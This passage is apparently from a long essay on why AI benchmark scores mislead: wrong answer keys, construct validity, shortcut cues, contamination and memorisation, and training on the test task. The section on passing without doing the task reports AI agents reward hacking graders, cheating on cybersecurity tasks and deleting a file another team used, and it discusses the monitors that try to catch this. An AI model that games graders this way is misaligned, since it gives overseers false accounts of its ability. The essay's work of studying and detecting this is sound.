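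Those reviewers did not have to check every answer in full, and The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that they spent only a few minutes on each question. In 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, noticed odd answers when it tried its agents on the chemistry and biology questions. It then used its own research tools and a team of experts in the two fields to compare the answers and the reasoning behind them with published work. They found peer-reviewed evidence that directly contradicted the official answer for 29% (±3.7 points) of the text-only questions. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson. Chemists have made only five atoms of it, and they expect it to be a solid rather than a gas.

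The makers then ran their own check. In a revised preprint of *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) reported an expert disagreement rate of about 18% for questions in biology, chemistry and health, and argued that this is normal for such difficult material. The rate would be 25% if a single dissenting expert were enough to flag a question, so much of the gap between 18% and 29% depends on how much disagreement it takes to call an answer wrong. Either way, an expert who knew the correct answer to every question in these subjects would probably score only about 70% to 80%.

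The errors affect the total score less, because biology, medicine and chemistry make up only 18% of the exam. Even at the error rate FutureHouse estimated, errors in those subjects would affect about 5% of all questions. Better models lose more points to wrong keys. If 18% of the keys are wrong, a model that can solve 3% of the questions loses half a percentage point, while one that can solve 90% loses 16. GPT-4o scored 2.7% when the exam was new, so wrong keys hardly mattered at that stage.

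In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions, accepting 668 unchanged, repairing 1,143 and leaving 689 as uncertain. These counts don't mean that three quarters of the exam was wrong, because the standard for acceptance was strict and the uncertain group includes subjects in which experts lack a firm way to settle the answer. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions where the original wording or answer was faulty.

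That gain may be overstated. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, and they used models' answers as evidence both to find errors and to correct them. Human experts made the final decisions, but if the models' answers influenced some of those decisions, part of the gain comes from changing the keys to match the models.

### Passing without doing the task

An agent can open files, run programs and sometimes reach the internet, so it may be able to satisfy the grader without doing the work, whereas a model answering a multiple-choice question can only pick an option. This is usually called reward hacking, which OpenAI defines as exploiting shortcuts in the task or the scoring to get credit without showing the behaviour under test. Reward hacking raises $s$, the share of bad work that passes, by different amounts for different models. If one agent honestly solves 70%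 of the tasks and another honestly solves 60% but gets the grader to pass half of its failures, the second scores higher, at 80%.

In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Some figures in the table come directly from the tracker, and the others are tracker figures reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

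| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Four models with public weights fell between 16.6% and 44.1%. The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), so small differences near the top of the table mean little, but chance does not explain the gap between 4% and 50%.

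One can't simply subtract these rates from a model's score on another benchmark, because they apply to Gray Swan's own scenarios and its definition covers more than fooling a grader. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a file that another team was using. Still, Gemini 3.8 Flash is one of the four models whose launch scores on DeepSWE lay within 8 points of each other. Gray Swan's result is a good reason to inspect that model's DeepSWE runs before trusting its score of 73.7%, though it does not show that the model cheated there.

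The wording of the rules can also affect whether a model uses outside help. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told OpenAI's Astra model that a test would measure its ability at chess, and the model used a chess program in all 20 games. When Hoang added a definition of "your own ability", the model used one in none of five games. Whether the first 20 games count as cheating depends on how one reads the original instruction.

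*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) measured how much cheating can add to a benchmark score. The audit covered 1,518 runs by 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. With ordinary instructions, the average pass rate was 41.5%, but only 26.1% of attempts passed without cheating. A model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so 26.1% is a lower limit on what the models could do. Strict warnings reduced the share of runs with cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still got some passes by cheating.

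Earlier reviews had found far less cheating. NIST detected it in 0.3% of its records from the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench, although NIST used runs collected for other purposes and warned that its tool could have missed cases.

### How far models can check the tests

OpenAI concludes from its audit that benchmark flaws are now easier to find, because models have become good enough to inspect prompts, tests and attempts on a scale that used to be too expensive. If that is right, benchmark makers can afford to fix faulty benchmarks.

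Some checks take very little effort. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, flagged each multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly and compared it with the original exam. In one high-school exam with 25 such questions, two keys were wrong. This method cannot find a wrong key that the models agree with. For agent benchmarks, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which coding agents search for weaknesses in the grading so that designers can repair them.

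The SWE-Bench Pro audit suggests that agents are weakest at finding low-coverage tests, which inflate scores by letting incomplete work pass. The agents and the engineers differed most over this fault. It was the engineers' most common complaint in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. The human review also took a lot of work, since five engineers reviewed each of 286 tasks, making 1,430 separate reviews.

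Evidence on whether models can spot cheating is mixed. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared a model judge with human reviewers on programming problems and found the judge highly effective in clear cases. Extra hidden tests added very little. Cheating is harder to spot in long runs. Meta's HackBench contains 169 records of research agents at work, averaging 264 commands each, of which typically only one is a cheat. 杨 (2026), in *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准*, reports that the best model at picking out the exact commands, Claude Opus 5, scored 64.88 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. Deciding only whether to discard a run is easier, but an auditor would still miss some cheats. UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, therefore treats the counts from its automated monitor as lower limits.

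Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that human inspectors can be unreliable too, and instead plants shortcuts in the tasks and uses a program to detect when an agent takes them. This gives a reliable count of how often agents take the planted shortcuts, though an agent may still find one that nobody planted.

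## Whether the questions represent the capability

A test with a perfect answer key and a strict grader can still measure the wrong thing. If most of the bookkeeping questions were about definitions, a model could get 95% without being able to balance a ledger. The test would have weak construct validity as a measure of bookkeeping. The term comes from psychology, where researchers in the 1950s needed a way to judge tests of things nobody can observe directly, such as personality. Tests of "reasoning" and "language understanding" have the same problem.

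### From science questions to "reasoning"

GPQA-Diamond's questions cover biology, physics and chemistry at graduate level, and people often cite scores on it as evidence of reasoning. Suppose a model gets 80%. Before that can count as evidence, somebody has to say what reasoning is, for example combining known facts in several steps to reach a conclusion that nobody supplied. The questions must then require it. Predicting the product of a chemical reaction may take a student five steps of deduction, but a model that has read about that reaction needs only to remember it. If a model can answer a share $k$ of the questions from memory or from cues, and reasons its way to the right answer on a share $r$ of the rest, its accuracy is

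$$p = k + (1-k)\,r.$$

A model would score 80% if $k$ were 0 and $r$ were 80%, if $k$ were 50% and $r$ were 60%, or if $k$ were 80% and the model could not reason at all. Wrong answers are ambiguous too, since a model may reason well but lack one fact about an enzyme.

Psychologists look for several kinds of evidence that a test measures what it should. One is that the questions cover every important part of the ability. GPQA-Diamond doesn't ask for legal arguments or plans, so at best it covers reasoning about science. Another is that the scores agree with other measures of the same ability. If GPQA-Diamond measures reasoning, models that do well on it should also do well on logic puzzles that need no science, and its scores should agree less with those from quizzes that only test scientific facts. If its scores agreed more with the quizzes than with the puzzles, GPQA-Diamond would look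 more like a test of knowledge.

Buyers most need evidence that the score predicts performance outside the test. If laboratories gave several models their records of failed experiments, for example, the models with higher scores should find the cause more often. But prediction isn't enough to show what a test measures, because a model's size also predicts its performance on many tasks, and size isn't a measure of reasoning.

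### What benchmark makers offer as evidence

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed how benchmark makers handle these questions in *Measuring what Matters*. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, narrowed these to 2,189 with a keyword search, and then to 522 with a language model. A team of 29 experts selected and reviewed 445 of those.

Most of the articles (78.2%) defined what their benchmarks were meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, often because the concept, such as "harmlessness", has many possible meanings. Developers also sometimes disagree about what a given benchmark measures. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Just over half of the articles (53.4%) offered some evidence of construct validity, 35.2% compared their benchmark with others of the same kind, and 31.2% compared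 it with a more realistic setting.

The 53.4% is generous because it counts authors who only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. The reviewers' judgments were also somewhat uneven. On 46 articles that two people reviewed, agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review may also miss tests that companies publish without peer review.

The same questions can support one claim about a model but not another. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics word problems. Bean and colleagues consider it a generally valid test of school mathematics, but they want a clearer argument from anyone who uses it to test logical reasoning. They also point to AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers chosen to be easy to work with by hand, so a good score wouldn't predict how well a model handles large numbers.

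### Can any set of tasks stand for general ability?

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue that no dataset can measure general ability. The title comes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that supposedly contains everything. Its rooms are a jumble, with one just for carrots, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. A benchmark is also finite, and particular people made it from whatever they had at hand. They argue that adding tasks doesn't solve this, just as adding rooms wouldn't complete the museum.

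Their main examples are ImageNet and GLUE. In ImageNet, 45% of the pictures came from the United States and about 1% from China. GLUE is a collection of language tasks that its makers presented as a test of general language understanding. They got 30 proposals from an informal survey of colleagues, then narrowed them down largely on practical grounds such as licences and file formats, without starting from a theory of what understanding a language involves. Yet in 2021 Microsoft called a model's result on GLUE's successor "an important milestone toward general AI".

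A finite benchmark can be representative if its questions are drawn at random from the tasks it is meant to cover. A poll of 1,000 voters can represent millions this way because the pollster knows who the voters are. A bookkeeping test could come close by drawing entries at random from the ledgers of many firms. But nobody has a list of all the tasks that require intelligence, so the results of a "general" benchmark depend on which tasks its makers chose. Two groups could choose different tasks and rank the same models differently, and there would be no population of tasks to check either ranking against.

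So the argument applies well to claims of general ability but barely to narrow tests. Raji and colleagues themselves recommend benchmarks for concrete, well-defined tasks. One could still object that human intelligence tests also contain only a few kinds of task, yet their results give some indication of how people do on others. An earlier argument addresses whether this also holds for machines.

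### Skill that developers can buy

A person who plays chess well must have learned it, so we can expect them to be able to learn other things too. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, points out that this inference fails for a program, whose skill may come from rules that its programmers wrote or from an enormous number of examples. With enough of either, developers can make a program as skilled as they like at a known task, and it may still be unable to learn anything else.

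Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what its makers built in and how much experience it has had. Suppose two programs both get 80% on the bookkeeping test, one after 500 worked examples and the other after 5 million. If they started with the same built-in knowledge, the first is more intelligent by this definition.

This is a sound objection to inferring learning ability from skill, but not every user needs learning ability. Chollet accepts that skill is the right measure when people want the system to do exactly the specified task and nothing else. A firm with routine accounts needn't care whether the developer achieved that skill by training the model on a lot of data. It should care if the tax rules are about to change, because the model will have to apply rules it has never seen.

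The definition itself is easier to dispute. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts efficient learning as a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence. A system that learned slowly but could eventually do almost any job would rate poorly by this definition, which seems odd.

Chollet proposed a set of abstract puzzles, now known as ARC-AGI, that are easy for people and hard to solve by memorising. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the worry that such a benchmark measures only aptitude for one class of puzzle, which is the same objection Raji makes. Money helps here too. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high ARC-AGI score. Paying for computing isn't the same as paying for practice, but a reader who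 sees only the score can't tell how much either contributed.

### Answering without the question

Multiple-choice questions often contain unintended clues to the answer. Suppose the options for the question about prepaid rent are 0, 3,000, 9,000 and 12,000. A model given only these options can infer that the task is to split a payment, because 3,000 and 9,000 add up to 12,000, and pick one of the two parts. This raises its chance of being right from 25% to 50% without any bookkeeping. The wording of a question can also contain clues, as when a patient's age and symptoms suggest the usual diagnosis without the X-ray. Such ways of reaching the right answer are called shortcuts.

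To find shortcuts, researchers remove a part of the item that should be essential and measure how much of the score remains. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) reports that GPT-5, given only the answer options, scored 55.7% on ARC, a school science test unrelated to Chollet's puzzles of the same name. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports 51% on MMMU-Pro with neither the question nor the picture that normally comes with it. MMMU-Pro has ten options per question, so guessing would earn 10%. A single model detects shortcuts unreliably, so *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for checking such tests, uses a majority vote of three models.

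Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, did the same with images. They gave four leading models the questions from six visual benchmarks without the images, and didn't mention that anything was missing. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy.

Some of this is luck. On MicroVQA, a microscopy test with five options, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with the images and 43.8% without, so it kept 71% of its accuracy. But guessing alone would earn 20%. If we count only what the model scored above that, it kept

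$$\frac{43.8-20}{61.5-20} \approx 57\%.$$

That is still more than half of what was supposed to be visual skill.

Asadi and colleagues also took a small language model that cannot process images and trained it on the public questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading models they tested, which did see the X-rays, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The base model was a year older than the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have seen the test. It must have picked up patterns in the questions and options. A top score on this benchmark therefore doesn't require looking at an X-ray, though this doesn't prove that the other models relied on the same patterns.

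Their proposed remedy is less convincing. They deleted every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image, which removed 74% to 77% of three benchmarks and changed the model rankings on two of them. But if three models guessed at random among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions ($1-0.8^3$), so the filter must have deleted many sound ones. GPT-5.1 scored only 15.4% on the remaining MicroVQA questions, which is below chance. One possible reason is that questions with wrong answer keys tend to remain after this sort of filter, as they did in Humanity's Last Exam.

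Some visual tests do have questions that need the image. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, found that the image added between 1 and 77 points of accuracy across ten domains, from chest X-rays to documents. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open models lost 34 to 61 points on the benchmark's easiest questions when the image was missing.

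### Taking the options away

A model that can answer from the options alone may still work the problem out when it sees the question. Removing the options and keeping the question shows more directly how much the score depends on the options.

Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, gave twelve models 2,576 medical exam questions, first with answer options and then without. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Another model marked the answers given without options, and a human expert who checked 50 of its verdicts agreed with 49.

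Shortcuts don't account for all of those 31 points. Options also show a model what kind of answer is expected, and a question like "which of these drugs is safest?" has no definite answer without the list. Doctors would presumably lose points without options too, but the study has human scores only for multiple choice. A doctor seeing a patient isn't given four options to choose from, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to unaided diagnosis.

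The format also affected comparisons between models. Larger models led smaller ones from the same developer by an average of 10.1 points with the answer options and 13.4 without them. The two models specialised in medicine lost the most when the options were removed, 40.0 and 37.6 points. A hospital that chose a small or specialised model by its multiple-choice score could find it less accurate than expected when doctors asked open questions.

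Nananukul and Kejriwal also showed the models only the options and asked them to reconstruct the question. The best model could do this for about a quarter of the questions, whether by remembering them or by inferring them from the options. But every model correctly answered between 56% and 71% of all questions without being able to reconstruct them. The ability to reconstruct questions therefore doesn't explain most of the multiple-choice score.

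### When scores rise together

A common defence of benchmarks is that a model that does well on one usually does well on others. If the same models score highest on tests of logic, sarcasm and geometry, the tests may all measure one underlying ability, and the flaws of each may matter less. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found such a shared factor and called it "artificial general ability". Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tested this idea on a much larger collection of results.

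The data covered 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. The average rank correlation between two tasks was 0.64, where 1 means that the models rank in the same order on both tasks and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. Correlations for individual pairs of tasks ranged from 0.11 to 0.93. Kearns used factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that could explain the correlations. A single factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks had in common.

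That factor also tracked the models' size. In a primary school, shoe size correlates with reading ability because both increase with age, so someone running a factor analysis that included shoe size might mistake the effect of age for a talent. When Kearns subtracted the part of each score that model size predicted, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains only part of the pattern. The rest might be general ability, but it might also be better training data or skill at multiple choice, the format of all 19 tasks.

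Kearns's own model builds size in from the start:

$$B' = L\,[\,w \log n\,] + E.$$

Here $B'$ holds the scores, adjusted for guessing and for the S-shaped curve along which they usually rise, and $n$ is the number of parameters in each model. The weights $w$ describe how strongly size contributes to each of five hidden capabilities, $L$ describes how much each task depends on each capability, and $E$ is what remains unexplained. In this version the dominant factor disappeared, and the two largest capabilities accounted for 41% and 36% of the shared variation.

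Kearns concludes that the general factor was mostly a stand-in for size. But in the thesis, a version with the same S-shaped curve and no term for size split in nearly the same way, into 41% and 37%. The curve seems to have broken up the general factor, so whether the data show one ability or several depends on a technical choice about how scores should rise.

Kearns also hid each task in turn and predicted the best models' scores on it from the other 18. The average squared error was 1.16, against 1.47 for an existing method that also uses other benchmarks, but the difference was not statistically significant ($p = 0.637$), and about 70% of the improvement came from a single task. Both methods did far better than a prediction from model size alone, which had an error of 3.56. This result is the best evidence in the thesis for defenders of benchmarks, since it means scores on some tasks help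 predict scores on others, beyond what the number of parameters predicts.

A shared factor is therefore a reasonable basis for predicting one benchmark from another, at least across models as varied as these, which ranged from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. It is much weaker evidence of how five leading models of similar strength would rank. It also can't identify the ability that the tests share, because tests with the same shortcut would correlate too. And a correlation between tests doesn't show how well a model performs on them. In the medical study, GPT-5.6 Luna was still the strongest model without the answer options, but its score fell sharply, and a doctor relying on its answers would have noticed the drop more than the ranking.

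## When the model has already seen the test

A model can also do well on the bookkeeping test because its developer trained it on the questions. If a model has the skill to solve a share $a$ of the questions and has memorised the answers to a share $c$, memorisation raises its accuracy by $c(1-a)$. This assumes the memorised questions are as hard as the rest. Memorising a fifth of the answers adds 8 percentage points for a model that could solve 60% of the questions by skill, but only 1 point for a model that could solve 95%. This contamination therefore inflates the scores of weak models most and is hardest to notice in strong ones.

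A developer who trains a model on the same type of task, such as other multiple-choice questions about accounts, will also raise its score, but this breaks no rule, and the model may learn something useful. Training on close copies of the test questions falls somewhere between this and training on the test itself.

### How test questions get into training data

Most contamination is probably accidental, because developers gather training text from the same public websites where researchers publish tests. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes how new benchmarks quickly spread to other repositories, forums and derived datasets, so a developer who blocks the original page may still collect the questions. Even a test behind a login can contaminate a new model through distillation, where a developer trains the model on the outputs of an older one that has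 seen the test.

Removing exact copies of test questions from the training data isn't enough. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that paraphrases, fragments of solutions, discussions and synthetic data (training text written by models) can also lead a model to the answer. The question about prepaid rent might reappear in Spanish, in a forum thread about why the answer is 3,000, or as an exercise in which a dentist pays 24,000 on 1 September for a year's insurance. That exercise has different numbers and few of the same words, but a model that learns to solve it can solve the rent question.

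Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for such near copies in the training data of Olmo 3, which its developers publish. They searched 1% of the general training text and all the data from later stages, about 260 gigabytes in total. For each problem in two programming benchmarks, they selected the most similar training texts and had another model judge which were near copies. They found at least one for 76% of the CodeForces problems and for every problem in MBPP. The MBPP result is less alarming than it sounds, because MBPP includes basic exercises, such as flattening a nested list, that one would expect to find in any large collection of code.

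### Searching the training data

The usual way to find contamination is to search the training data for long runs of words or characters that also appear in a test item. OpenAI looked for 13 matching words in a row for GPT-3 and 50 matching characters for GPT-4. For most leading models, only the developer has the training data. The search also produces false alarms, because a reading test that quotes Wikipedia will match Wikipedia even if nobody leaked the questions, as Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) note in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*.

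The main weakness of filtering test items out of training data is that it misses reworded copies. Spiesberger and colleagues ran several published filters on the near copies they had confirmed, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of them. All the filters together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces copies and 0.6% of the MBPP copies. Filtering can also miss exact copies. At least 49.5% of the test items in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, were in Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data, although the Olmo team had filtered its data and reported scores on that benchmark. The team has since fixed the error.

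Some developers now also check for similar meaning. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks to find exact matches, near duplicates and tasks that pose essentially the same problem. This check is feasible for a small set of training tasks, but much harder for the trillions of words in a general training corpus.

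### Checking for a memory of the published order

Oren and colleagues devised a test that doesn't need the training data. Suppose the bookkeeping questions are online in one file, in an arbitrary order. A model that has never seen the file has no reason to expect that order over any other, but a model that has memorised it will find the published order more likely. The test splits the items into groups and calculates for each group $i$

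$$s_i = \log p(\text{published order}) - \text{average of } \log p(\text{shuffled orders}),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the text. If the average of $s_i$ is clearly above zero, the model has probably seen the file.

This method has a known rate of false alarms, provided the published order really is arbitrary. But it requires the model's probabilities, which companies often don't reveal for closed models, and it detects only word-for-word copies of the test. When Oren and colleagues planted ten test sets in the training data of a small model, the method detected all seven that occurred at least ten times but missed all three that occurred once. In further trials, it became reliable at around four copies.

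They then checked four public models, including LLaMA 2 and Mistral 7B, on eight benchmarks and found little sign of contamination. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) used the same method on multilingual benchmarks and flagged every model it tested except the base version of Gemma. Such results need checking, because the method can flag a model that has never seen a dataset if the dataset keeps questions about the same passage together.

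### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

A simpler method is to show a model part of a test item and ask for the rest. Anyone with access to the model can try this. A long word-for-word answer is strong evidence that the model has seen the item, though a short or obvious one may be a good guess. A failure shows little, because a model may have learned from an item without being able to recite it.

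OpenAI used an elaborate version of this method when it retired SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. The benchmark's 500 tasks came from 12 open-source Python projects, and three software engineers had checked each task before its release. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from limits in the models or flaws in the tasks.

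OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks, or 27.6% of the benchmark, that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found that 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) had tests or descriptions so faulty that even the best model or engineer would find the task extremely difficult or impossible.

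In 49 of these tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the task, so working solutions with a different name failed. In another 26, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description. One description covered only one of three faults that the original programmers had fixed together, but the tests checked all three. The other 7 tasks had various problems.

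The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that were hard for o3. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. But a model that failed all of them could score at most 83.6%, which was less than 3 points above the best score at the time.

Tests that require unstated details also favour a model that can recall the original solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them, a task on the Django software, required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. A better programmer who didn't know this could easily have failed.

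To measure the extent of the problem, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 was given the original fix and had 15 turns to draw details out of the model it was questioning. One model judged how much each answer revealed. In the strongest cases, another checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much itself. People then reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

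All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Given a hint about a missing username, GPT-5.2 produced a fix that also handled a missing password, as the original fix does. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a task's description and the exact fix from the task's identifier alone.

This is good evidence that models from all three companies had seen some of the solutions. We can't tell how much this raised their scores, because OpenAI published examples but not the share of tasks affected. The models may have seen the solutions outside the benchmark, since the fixes are now part of the public code of Django and the other projects. A model's knowledge of that code is useful to someone who works on Django, but not to a company that wants help with its private software.

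OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, where it had found fewer and milder cases and no complete fix reproduced word for word. There were signs of memorisation on that benchmark too, even before OpenAI withdrew its recommendation over the broken tasks. Ganhotra notes that when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it included a footnote about evidence of memorisation on SWE-Bench Pro. Anthropic disclosed when it launched Opus 4.7 that its memorisation checks had flagged some of the problems in three versions of SWE-bench, but both companies still reported their scores.

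### Writing a new test of the same kind

Researchers can also write new questions similar to the old ones and see whether scores fall. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems. Their new test, GSM1k, cost Scale AI about $180,000.

The method only works if the new questions are as hard as the old ones. The writers, who were not allowed to use language models, saw three GSM8K problems at a time and wrote new ones with a similar number of steps. Other people solved each problem without seeing the answer, and the researchers discarded any problem whose answers didn't match. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed all the checks, and the researchers kept 1,205 whose answers were similar in size to those in GSM8K.

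People asked to pick out the one new problem among five were right 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 problems from GSM8K or 4.36 from the new test, GSM1k, so GSM1k was no harder and perhaps slightly easier.

The table shows some of the results for models of that time.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 |
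| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 |
| Mixtral-8x22B-Instruct | 87.2% | 84.6% | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | −0.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | −2.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 79.7% | 83.5% | −3.8 |

For a model that scores about 80%, chance can produce a difference of 3 points in either direction. The size of the drop also depended on the prompt. With a different prompt, Llama 3 8B Instruct dropped by only 2.3 points, while the drop for one version of Gemini 1.5 Pro grew from 0.5 to 3.5 points. Patterns across a family of models are more trustworthy, and nearly all the Phi and Mistral models did worse on the new questions.

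The strongest models' scores barely dropped. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their developers may have been more careful about contamination, or that the models were good enough to solve the problems whether or not they had seen them. They lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop, and it would be odd for Mistral to have cleaned the data for that model alone. The formula at the start of this section also supports this explanation, since a model that can solve 92.9% of such problems would gain less than 4 points even from memorising half the test. GPT-4o's small drop is good evidence that it could do school arithmetic, but not that it had never seen GSM8K.

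A large drop does not prove that the questions leaked. Models that gave a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops, yet gave the text a relatively low probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that it learned the solution patterns from synthetic data. They also suggest that developers may collect training data similar to a benchmark, or choose between versions of a model by their benchmark scores.

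### Practising for the exam

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) uses "training on the test task" to mean any use of knowledge about a test during training, such as adding question-and-answer exercises to the training data or choosing the mix of data that gives the best benchmark results. The paper considers the practice acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but argues that it makes comparisons between models misleading.

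They tested 56 models that had not yet been tuned for chat, and described their accuracy $A$ as

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \epsilon.$$

Here $C$ is the amount of computation used in training, $c_e$ is the point at which scores begin to rise, $\alpha$ is how fast they rise after that, $r$ is the score from guessing and $\epsilon$ is random noise. $N$ is 1 for models trained after November 2023, around when developers began to report such practices, and 0 for older models. So $\theta$ is the lead of newer models over older ones trained with the same amount of computation. It was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

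The researchers then gave every model the same preparation. Each model trained on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests before taking MMLU, and on about 600,000 mathematics problems before taking GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the newer models' lead shrank to half a point on both benchmarks. The researchers also created such a lead by giving this preparation to only some of the older models, which then led the rest by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. The lead disappeared again after all of these models received further training.

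To test whether the original lead came from practice or from leaked questions, the researchers used two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, in two formats. In the standard format, the prompt doesn't list the options, and the model's answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had almost no lead in this format. When the prompt listed all the options, as MMLU does, newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points. Memorised questions should have helped in both formats, so the newer models were probably just better at multiple choice.

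Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare their remedy to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers let everyone train at altitude rather than banning it. Comparing models after equal preparation is most useful to a firm that plans to train a model further on its own tasks, while a firm that will use the model as sold should care about the unadjusted score, because it benefits from whatever practice the developer provided.

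The remedy also requires suitable training data and permission to train the model. Wang and Heckel (2026) found in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* that one small model's score on MATH-500, a mathematics test, varied by over 16 points depending on which data they used to prepare it. Their alternative needs only one question with its answer. The model first practises on that question, then trains on the test questions without their answers, earning a reward whenever its answer matches the one it gives most often.

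With this preparation, Qwen2.5-Math-7B nearly caught up with versions of itself that other researchers had trained to reason better. Their reported lead had averaged 27 points. Wang and Heckel conclude that much of that lead came from familiarity with the task, though a version trained on the outputs of the stronger DeepSeek-R1 stayed ahead.

Another possible explanation is that the extra practice helped Qwen recall answers it had already seen. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5's training data was contaminated with common mathematics benchmarks, including MATH-500. That would help explain why Qwen2.5 improved in some studies even when it was rewarded at random, which seldom worked for Llama models. Wang and Heckel found that the gains extended to questions left out of the practice, but Qwen could have seen those earlier too. They also found a similar pattern in Llama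 models, so recall is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### How much contamination changes scores

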